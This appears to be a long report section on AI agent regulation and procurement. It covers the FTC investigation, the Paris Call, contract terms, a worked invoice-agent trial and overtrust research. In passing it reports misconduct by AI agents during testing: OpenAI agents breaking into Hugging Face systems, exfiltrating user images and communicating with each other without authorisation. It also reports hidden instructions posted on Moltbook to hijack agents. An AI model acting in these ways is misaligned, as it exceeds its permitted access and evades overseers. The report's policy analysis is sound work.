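The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. One day earlier, technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The investigation had been open since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Brinsa writes that officials say it began before OpenAI's July disclosure. If so, the disclosures didn't prompt the investigation, though they gave the FTC much more to examine.

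On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but gave no details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

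Investigators can use incident records and marketing from the same months to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. Suppose a staff report from May described an agent on the internet, and the vendor's sales presentation from June promised that its agents were isolated. The FTC could ask whether the promise was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the purchase. According to Brinsa, an instruction telling a model that it has no internet access isn't advertising, but a similar statement to a business customer might be.

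The FTC could also allege unfairness, which doesn't require a false statement. It would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. General worry about powerful AI would not be enough. On 25 September, OpenAI said its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. That disclosure may be more relevant because it involved consumers directly.

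Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it received the demand for testimony. It told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. Companies list many risks when they offer shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. By early December, the investigation seems to have produced no complaint, settlement or finding against either company, and the FTC may close it without alleging that anyone broke the law.

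On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI separately under consumer protection laws. No court has yet tested the allegations, most of which concern ChatGPT's conversations. Iowa, for example, alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted industry-wide policies.

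*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's complaint also cites the agents' break-in at Hugging Face and asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The request makes some sense, since the harm happened during testing. But developers also learn which safeguards a model needs by testing it, so a long halt would reduce the evidence about safety as well as the danger. The length of the halt would depend largely on how quickly the monitors could do their work.

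### Better statements or fewer of them

One argument for holding companies to their safety statements is that it makes the statements more dependable. If a false claim about isolation can lead to a lawsuit, a careful company will test the isolation before making the claim, so buyers can give the claim some weight.

The opposite worry is that companies will learn to say less. Suppose two developers have equally risky agents, but only one checks its test records. It reads 141,000 of them, finds three break-ins and publishes them. When a regulator asks for incident reports, that developer submits far more than the other, which has almost nothing to report. Its lawyer might reasonably advise it to search less thoroughly next time, or to replace specific statements with vague ones that nobody can disprove.

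Outside evaluators could face the same problem. Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, which has investigated the Hugging Face incident. If companies expect a regulator to obtain an evaluator's files, some may give evaluators less access.

Less disclosure would also make other companies less safe. Anthropic found its own incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it urged other developers to do similar reviews. Victims can't always be relied on to disclose incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the public might never have heard of Anthropic's incidents if the company hadn't disclosed them.

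Even if a developer never looks for safety problems, the FTC can demand the underlying test records as well as the reports that staff chose to write. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. Demanding records helps only if they still exist, and a company that deletes its logs after a week has little to hand over.

Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. OpenAI's disclosures became more detailed over the summer. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI followed with a 37-page technical report in August. But that was before the FTC confirmed its investigation, so it is weak evidence of how companies will behave now that they expect regulators to use what they publish. Stan reports that OpenAI has promised to keep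 sharing details of incidents. Comparing its next few reports with the one from August would be a reasonable test.

The worry about silence applies mainly to voluntary disclosure. If a company must keep its logs and report serious incidents within a fixed time, it gains much less by not looking for problems, and penalties for false statements are less likely to backfire. In October, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and remediate immediately after an incident. How well the mandate works will depend on what counts as an incident and whether anyone checks for unreported ones.

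### What an independent auditor would need

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was useful but narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which included much of the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents' first message dates from 12 May, and their activity inside OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, so the review covered seven of the 69 days.

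A longer period matters because the causes can arise months before the damage. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. An investigator could not have established that from one week of test records. For this reason, METR wants outside experts to be able to analyse training data. It also wants them to be able to run the models themselves.

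An auditor who could run the model could answer questions that can't be answered from old records. Anthropic thinks that Claude might have behaved differently if the instructions had truthfully described its internet access. An auditor could repeat the test in a properly sealed copy of the environment, with true instructions in half the runs and false ones in the rest, and compare how often the model attacked something it shouldn't. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models.

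Auditors also need to be free to publish unwelcome findings. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Such a statement helps readers judge a report even when they can't see what was removed. Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's assessment of the company's research speed harder to check.

An audit of an agent that a business already uses would instead check the agent's permissions and records. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on managing the risks of agents, includes among its principles least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its job requires), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment and resilience to attack. For the shop's refund agent, an auditor could compare the $50 limit in the contract with the agent's credentials, and try to get a $51 refund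 through. The auditor would also need the logs to trace each refund to a particular agent and version, and to see which refunds a person approved.

### What the Paris Call requires

Some of these ideas appear in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026. Published lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that a list from the Canadian prime minister's office has six countries and ten companies, and that the declaration remains open to new signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed,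 according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Subject | What the text commits signatories to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Developers disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much detail, and by when |
| Outside evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides what is appropriate, and what evaluators may see |
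| Shutdown | Developers build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use | What should trigger a shutdown, and who tests that it works |
| Test results | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | What counts as sensitive |
| Incidents | Signatories share information and "recognize the value" of stronger reporting | Which incidents they must report, and how fast |

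Another, more strongly worded passage commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This commitment could become demanding if governments adopt strict standards, but the declaration sets no standards or penalties of its own. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration because it lacks enforcement power, and notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk.

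The commitments for developers also concern advanced models. A company that builds an agent on one of these models has no duties under the commitments, and a buyer can't infer from the model developer's signature that anyone has tested the finished product.

The shutdown commitment bears most directly on the summer's events because it covers models that a company is still testing. But someone has to notice a problem before shutting a model down. OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

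## Trials and contracts in procurement

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract. The buyer can ask to test an agent on the buyer's own work, and can walk away if the vendor refuses. Large public buyers have turned such requests into standing rules, which private companies can copy.

### Rules for US federal buyers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025. Before choosing a product, an agency must test the vendors' proposals "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must also let the agency keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. In its independent evaluations, the agency must use test data that it has defined. These data should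 resemble the agency's real work as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to them.

Other protections are optional. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies need only consider asking vendors for advance notice of new AI features.

The memo doesn't mention agents, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include them. The definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so the rules might not cover an agent inside ordinary accounting software. That depends on whether the software is widely available and has substantial uses besides AI.

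A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with those principles in their contracts for language models. It also requires a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. These terms concern bias in a model's answers and don't help a buyer find out whether an agent can do a job.

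The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts for other agencies to use. Its new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and names agentic systems among the products it covers, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause also covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time.

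Several terms would be useful to any buyer of agents. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes them along with their limits:

| Subject | What the contractor must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | Offer access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Requires only "reasonable efforts", and less if another company controls the model's retirement |
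| Changes that make the model worse | Notify the buyer within seven days | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| Testing | Let the government run its own benchmarks on the system its staff use | Requires only "best efforts" to supply the testing tools |
| Records | Provide a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, sources and access by human reviewers | Covers only what the system does and records |

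The limit on records could matter a lot, because a contractor can hand over very little if its agent keeps few records. Zava suggests retrieving one of these summaries during the pilot and checking what is missing.

### Guidance in other places, and whether buyers follow it

The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) predates today's agents by years, but newer British guidance covers them. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for testing AI in the public sector, includes agentic systems. Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published that November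 by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, sets out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or deploy agents.

This guidance mostly leaves the contract terms to the buyer. For example, the UK Government's *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* says public buyers "may wish to require" suppliers to declare AI used in delivering a service.

Australia and Canada have written guidance specifically for agents. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for defined measures of success and for tests of efficiency, performance, safety, fairness and robustness. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* emphasises oversight and auditability because agents can act on other systems.

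In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the EU's model contract clauses for AI. A public buyer can attach the full version to a contract for high-risk AI, or a lighter version to contracts for other AI. The full version includes duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The clauses are voluntary and address AI systems in general rather than agents specifically.

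The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. In early 2026 it released a draft guide to benchmarking language models and started an initiative on standards for agents. Buyers can use methods from this work, but NIST doesn't certify that a particular agent is fit for purpose.

There is little evidence on how many buyers test agents properly, and no published audit seems to show what share try an agent on their own cases before paying for it. In *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), the trade body techUK says it thinks most organisations still fail to treat procurement as a point of control over AI, but this is a general judgment and not a count. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives public bodies' audit committees points to consider when they oversee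 AI projects.

Some public bodies run trials. A notice on the UK government's tender website, Contracts Finder (2026), describes a £405,400 contract from the environment department, Defra. The contractor was to introduce agents in two services between January and June 2026, assess how well they worked and gather evidence for future investment. The contract comes to about £200,000 per service, including building the agents.

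### Buying an agent for invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 2,000 invoices a month from its suppliers. Staff spend an average of six minutes on each, which costs $3 at $30 an hour. A vendor offers an agent for $0.75 per invoice and advertises that it "cuts invoice costs by 75%". The example and its results are invented.

The agent reads an invoice, matches it to the order and the delivery record, and schedules a payment, holds the invoice or passes it to staff. Before any test, the company writes down what counts as a correct result. The agent must either schedule the right amount to the right bank account, with the right tax and cost code, or hold an invoice that the company shouldn't pay. An invoice passed to staff counts as neither a success nor an error, but the staff's time counts as a cost.

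The company gives no partial credit, and neither do the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index. In IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent-washing*, Rivka Gewirtz Little of the identity-verification firm Socure describes agents that do well on two or three parts of a workflow but then produce "a terrible result" at a later part that determines the outcome. For example, an invoice agent could read every field correctly and still pay for goods that never arrived.

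Different kinds of error also need separate limits, because some do much more harm than others. An employee can fix a wrong cost code in a few minutes, but a duplicate payment may take weeks to recover. If a fraudster sends a copy of a real invoice with different bank details, the company could lose the full amount. The company therefore passes the agent only if at least 95% of the invoices it finishes are correct and it does not pay a changed bank account in any of 300 staged fraud attempts.

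The buyer sets the pass marks before seeing any results, because a manager who likes the product could otherwise decide afterwards that 91% is good enough. The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* similarly recommends defining an evaluation's objectives as early as possible.

### Choosing the cases and hiding the answers

The company takes 600 past invoices from many suppliers, picking 400 at random from its ordinary invoices and 200 from the hard ones, such as duplicates, part deliveries, credit notes and bills in foreign currencies. Two employees separately work out the correct answer for each invoice, then settle any disagreements. Taking the answers from the company's own books would be quicker, but would include the mistakes staff made the first time.

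The agent passes 100 of the 600 invoices to staff and finishes 500, of which 24 are wrong. Four of the errors are on ordinary invoices and 20 are on hard ones. Hard invoices make up a third of the test but only 15% of the company's real work, so the company has to reweight the results:

- Errors in the test: 24 ÷ 600 = 4%
- Expected errors in normal work: 0.85 × (4 ÷ 400) + 0.15 × (20 ÷ 200) = 2.35%

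At 2,000 invoices a month, an error rate of 2.35% means 47 errors a month. Without the extra hard cases, the test would have contained only about 90 hard invoices, and the company would have learned less about where the agent fails.

The vendor gets 50 other invoices to set up the agent. Keeping the test invoices secret is harder than OMB's rule suggests, because if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the invoices have to be sent there. The company can still withhold the answers, replace some of the invoices before each new round, and forbid the vendor by contract from training or adjusting the agent on the test invoices.

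### Running the agent in the shadow of the staff

The next step is a shadow trial, in which the agent works on real cases and the company compares its output with the staff's without using it. Tim Sanders of G2, a software review site, told CIO Dive that he had "a really hard time relying on vendor-supplied reliability statistics", because products that work in the lab meet messier conditions outside it. Eden Zoller of the research firm Omdia says that tests of agents need to last longer and cover more scenarios than tests of traditional AI models.

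The trial lasts a month so that it includes the rush before the accounts close. The agent can read the company's records but can't change them, and its payment requests go to a file instead of the bank. Staff process the same 2,000 invoices without seeing the agent's results. When the results differ, a senior accountant decides which is right without knowing which came from the agent. The accountant also checks a random sample of the matching results, because the staff and the agent may both have missed the same duplicate invoice.

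During the trial, someone logs every intervention, including its cause, how many minutes it took and who made it. This includes interventions by the vendor's staff, such as any adjustments an engineer makes to the agent.

The company also runs 60 of the invoices five times each to measure the agent's consistency.

A shadow trial doesn't show how suppliers would reply to the agent's questions, because suppliers don't receive them. Staff may also check the agent's work more carefully than they will six months later, because they aren't yet relying on it. The company could therefore start live use with invoices under $500 and have an employee approve each payment, then raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

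### How many cases are enough

A vendor may offer a short demonstration in which the agent handles 18 of 20 invoices correctly. That is a 90% success rate, but chance has a large influence on such a small test. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval narrows as the test grows:

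| Correct cases | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |

The demonstration is therefore compatible with an agent that fails on three invoices in ten.

Of the 500 invoices the agent finished in the company's own test, 476 (95.2%) were correct. That is above the 95% pass mark, but the confidence interval runs from 93% to 97%, so the agent's true accuracy may be slightly below it. The contract should specify whether the measured score or the lower end of the interval must reach 95%. The second rule would require 485 correct invoices out of 500. It protects the buyer from a lucky result but will sometimes reject an agent that meets the standard.

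For a rare error, such as paying a changed bank account, the buyer can calculate how high the failure rate could be after a trial with no failures. If the agent fails with probability f on each attempt, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is approximately 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 20 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). The buyer needs about 300 such attempts to support a claim of "below 1%", and about 3,000 for "below 0.1%".

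The buyer needs more attempts if any of them fail. Supporting a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 473 attempts if one fails and 628 if two fail. The buyer should choose the number of attempts in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the figures look good will eventually pass some bad agents.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the company runs 60 invoices five times each, the 300 results are not independent, because an agent that misreads one supplier's layout may do so every time. The same problem arises if half the test invoices come from one supplier. For the fraud test, the company should vary the supplier, the amount, the wording and the way the new bank details appear.

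### Cost per correct invoice

The vendor claims a 75% saving by comparing its fee of $0.75 with the $3 of staff time. This comparison leaves out the invoices the agent passes back, the time staff spend reviewing its work and the cost of its errors. It also assumes that the only alternative is to do everything by hand.

The company therefore tries simpler matching software during the same month. The software uses fixed rules to approve invoices whose price and quantity agree with the order, and sends the rest to staff. It finishes 1,200 of the 2,000 invoices. The agent finishes 1,700 and passes the other 300 to staff. These take 14 minutes each because they are harder than average. Reviewing an invoice the agent has finished takes a minute and a half. Each remaining error costs $50 on average.

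| Monthly cost | Staff only | Matching software and staff | Agent and staff | Software, then agent, then staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $0 | $600 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Staff time on invoices not finished automatically | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Review of the agent's work | $0 | $0 | $1,275 | $375 |
| Remaining errors | $1,500 (30) | $1,000 (20) | $750 (15) | $750 (15) |
| Total | $7,500 | $5,200 | $5,625 | $4,425 |
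| Correct invoices | 1,970 | 1,980 | 1,985 | 1,985 |
| Cost per correct invoice | $3.81 | $2.63 | $2.83 | $2.23 |

The agent cuts the cost per correct invoice by 26% compared with staff alone, but the matching software is cheaper still. The best arrangement uses the software for easy invoices, the agent for the middle group and staff for the hardest. A company that tested only the agent would have missed a larger saving.

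Staff review of the agent's work is worth its cost here. Without it, the company would save $1,275 a month but leave 37 more errors in the books, which would cost $1,850.

Adding the agent to the matching software saves $775 a month. If the trial and set-up cost $12,000, the company needs more than 15 months to recover the money. One payment of $30,000 to a fraudster would cancel more than three years of savings, and the $50 average doesn't include such a loss. Even 300 attempts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%, so the company also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent. It should require staff to call the supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone changes the supplier's bank details.

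### Terms that keep a claim checkable

A successful trial covers only the version that the buyer tested, so the contract has to let the buyer test later versions too. It starts with an acceptance test, which the agent must pass before the buyer pays for it or deploys it. The contract should state the pass marks, the number of cases, who grades them, and what happens after a failure. For example, the vendor might get one chance to fix the agent, followed by a test on new invoices. If the vendor could retry the same invoices, it could correct those errors without improving anything else.

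Access to logs lets the buyer investigate a wrong payment without depending on the vendor's explanation. For each invoice, the log should record the documents the agent read, the actions it took, its version and any person who intervened. The log won't necessarily show why the agent made a choice. Zava notes that GSA's clause describes the summary it requires as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A record of actions is still enough to establish, for example, that the agent never opened the delivery record.

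The buyer also needs notice of changes to the model, the instructions or the tools, and enough time to retest. GSA's minimum notice of 30 days for a major version leaves just enough time for a month-long shadow trial, while 15 days for a minor version is enough only to rerun stored cases. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. According to Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI planned to close its own tool for running evaluations on the same day, so a buyer that relied on it would also have had to rebuild its tests.

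Paying for verified outcomes gives the vendor a reason to get results right, but it can also reward guessing. Suppose the vendor earns $0.90 for each correct invoice and nothing for an invoice it passes to staff. The vendor then earns more by having the agent finish every doubtful case, because a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns $0.54 on average. If the buyer deducts $5 for each error, the same guess loses the vendor $1.46 on average, and finishing an invoice pays only when the agent is at least 85% likely to be right. The buyer can estimate the number of errors from a random sample, as long as the contract names someone to settle disputes.

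OMB advises agencies to check whether such measures match the result they want and whether they know the baseline performance. The wholesaler knows its baseline because it measured its own staff's errors during the trial.

Finally, the buyer needs to be able to switch vendors. OMB requires federal contracts to include protections such as data portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing, so that switching doesn't become too expensive. For an invoice agent, the buyer should be able to export its matching rules, the agent's notes on suppliers and the complete logs in a format that another product can read. GSA's clause also requires the contractor to delete the government's data when the contract ends, including copies in fine-tuned models and search indexes, and to document the deletion in writing.

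### Small buyers and fast-changing models

Most small companies can't afford all of this. A shop with 100 invoices a month might never recover the cost of a $12,000 trial, and a large vendor may refuse to change its standard contract for a customer that small. Public bodies have the same difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) found that British guidance left local councils with significant work to do in deciding how to put principles such as fairness and public benefit into practice.

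Similar firms could share the work of testing. If ten of them each contributed 60 invoices, a trade association could test several agents on 600 cases and publish the results. It would have to remove confidential details. It would also have to replace the cases regularly, because vendors would learn to do well on a fixed set. OMB told GSA to build an online repository of purchasing tools and resources, but only federal executive agencies may use it. Each firm would still need a short trial of its own, because a shared test can't show how an agent works with that firm's accounting software.

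A small buyer can also limit its potential losses instead of measuring them precisely. Sixty test cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%. That may be enough assurance if the agent prepares payments of up to $200 and the owner approves them, but not if it can empty the company's account. The buyer can ask for a monthly contract, which costs less to abandon than an annual one, and speak to customers who use the agent for the same job.

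When a vendor replaces its model, the company can reuse the invoices, answer key and grading rules from the first trial. It can test the new version on the 600 stored invoices in a day or two and reserve the shadow trial for larger changes. This answers the other objection to trials, which is that vendors replace models so quickly that a trial's results are out of date when it ends. A buyer who insisted on a full trial of every version might never deploy anything, and would keep paying for manual work that a better agent could already do.

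Continuous monitoring covers the period between tests. About 3% of the invoices that the agent finishes are wrong before review. Suppose staff stop reviewing every invoice and instead check a random 50 each week, and the company investigates whenever at least five of the 50 are wrong. If the agent's error rate stays at 3%, chance will cause a false alarm about once a year. If a model update raises the rate to 10%, the company has a 57% chance of noticing in the first week and an 81% chance within two. Checking 100 invoices a week would catch the change sooner but take twice as much staff time. Neither sample is large enough to detect a rise in rare errors such as payments to fraudsters, so the company should repeat the staged fraud attempts after every model update.

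## How inflated claims distort the perception of risk

A wholesaler that uses an AI agent to process invoices depends on employees to keep looking for errors. Suppose the agent gets 3% of invoices wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, leaving 0.6% of invoices wrong. If a salesperson persuades the reviewers that the agent is "99.9% accurate" and they then catch only 40% of the errors, 1.8% of invoices stay wrong, three times as many as before, even though the agent hasn't changed.

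Exaggeration can also do other harm. It can make a useful word meaningless or cause people to worry about the wrong danger, and people who have seen one claim turn out to be false may ignore a true warning. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

### Overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. One of the clearest experiments on how sellers' descriptions affect it involved a car. For Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, 90 drivers learned to use the same Cadillac, which could steer and control its speed on certain highways but needed an attentive driver. Some drivers, chosen at random, heard about "DriveAssist" from training materials that stressed the system's limits. The others heard about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its capabilities. Both versions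 contained the same basic safety information. Everyone then drove about 31 miles and answered questions:

| After the drive | DriveAssist group | AutonoDrive group |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the system doesn't react to vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it doesn't react to vehicles behind the car | 89% | 69% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

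The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone at the wheel. Yet before the drive, all but two of the 90 drivers knew they had to keep watching the road. Knowing this general rule did not prevent false beliefs about particular situations. Likewise, an employee may know that an agent's work needs checking but wrongly assume that the agent has compared each invoice with the delivery record.

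Experience did not reliably correct these beliefs. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve, and afterwards 62% did. A successful trial of an AI agent could similarly make users confident about cases that never came up in the trial.

The experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour. Singer and Jenness link hands-off driving and slow reactions to an in-person demonstration of the system, and their summary attributes neither to the name. The name and the sales emphasis also changed together, so the name's separate effect is unknown. In a German simulator study by Körber and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness describe, drivers who had read trust-promoting material looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly when the car handed back control, and were more likely to crash.

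Experiments with AI agents show that people miss errors, but the experiments reveal less about the effect of marketing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, while others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

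All 36 people worked under all three conditions, and the researchers did not vary what they told them about the agent, so a vendor's claim can't explain the missed defects. Repeated success may be enough to make people careless. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which even experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

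Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Reviewers' confidence when using a display is therefore poor evidence that they are catching errors.

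Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes earlier experiments in which people relied more on a system after learning its accuracy. That is sensible if the accuracy figure is true and applies to their work. As of early December 2026, no experiment seems to have given two groups of office workers the same agent with the same planted errors, told one group that it was "fully autonomous" and the other that it produced drafts, and compared how many errors each group caught.

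### A word that every seller uses

A claim should change a buyer's belief only if sellers are more likely to make it when it is true. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(claim | true) ÷ P(claim | false)

odds after the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a buyer thinks one in five agents on the market can do a certain job without supervision, which is odds of 1 to 4. The figures in this example are invented.

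| What the buyer learns | Probability if the agent can do the job | Probability if it can't | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor says "autonomous", as nearly all do | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| The same, but false claims are half as common | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| The agent passes a hard acceptance test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |

The buyer learns nothing from the advertisement in the first row. The word "autonomous" also becomes useless as a warning. A security manager with 50 "autonomous" products can't tell from the label which ones can move money without approval, and may examine all of them too lightly or spend time on harmless chatbots.

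Good vendors may also leave the market when buyers can't tell their products from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof described this effect in a 1970 paper on used cars, whose sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") while buyers don't. Suppose a good agent is worth $10,000 a year to a buyer and costs its vendor $7,000 to provide, while a bad one is worth $2,000 and costs $1,000. If half the agents are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $6,000. The good vendors would lose money at that price, so they leave, and buyers end up with bad agents worth $2,000. Each lost sale of a good agent would have left the buyer and vendor $3,000 a year better off in total.

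This outcome isn't inevitable. If 80% of the agents were good, the average value would be $8,400 and good vendors could stay. Buyers can also run trials. And a vendor may not know how well its agent will work with a particular buyer's software, whereas the sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of their cars. Nobody seems to have measured how many good vendors have left the market or lowered their standards because of inflated claims.

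A guarantee helps buyers judge an agent because it costs the vendor more if the agent is unreliable. If a vendor handles 2,000 invoices a month and pays $5 for each wrong one, a 1% error rate costs it $100 a month and a 10% error rate costs it $1,000. Offering the guarantee is therefore better evidence of reliability than calling the agent "autonomous". Penalties for false advertising work in a similar way, as long as vendors expect someone to enforce them.

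### Moltbook and the fear of independent machines

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like social network restricted to AI agents. Humans were supposed to mostly observe. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that it attracted wide attention from the public and the mainstream media. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), people were excited because they assumed the agents were doing something like socialising.

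Researchers soon found people behind much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified accounts by how irregularly they posted, on the assumption that an agent left alone posts at regular intervals. Posts from the irregular, "human-influenced" accounts were concentrated in promotion and spam, and some groups of similar posts came entirely from such accounts. The method is indirect, since a person can also write the instructions for an agent that posts at regular intervals.

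*When Agents Talk* (2026) looked at those instructions and concluded that Moltbook's agents "are not fully autonomous". Their owners wrote the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, though some gave their agents much more latitude than others. People also got around the checks meant to keep humans out, ran large spam campaigns, and posted hidden instructions intended to hijack other agents.

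Agents on Moltbook rarely conversed the way people do. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that only about 1% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued and that changes in their instructions explained more of the platform's activity than the models' abilities did.

But it would also be an exaggeration to say that humans ran it. *Form Without Function* also found that agents largely ignored soft guidance, so their owners did not control everything they did. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, drifted away from their declared personas, and objected when others broke a community's norms. Such behaviour can spread without a person writing each post.

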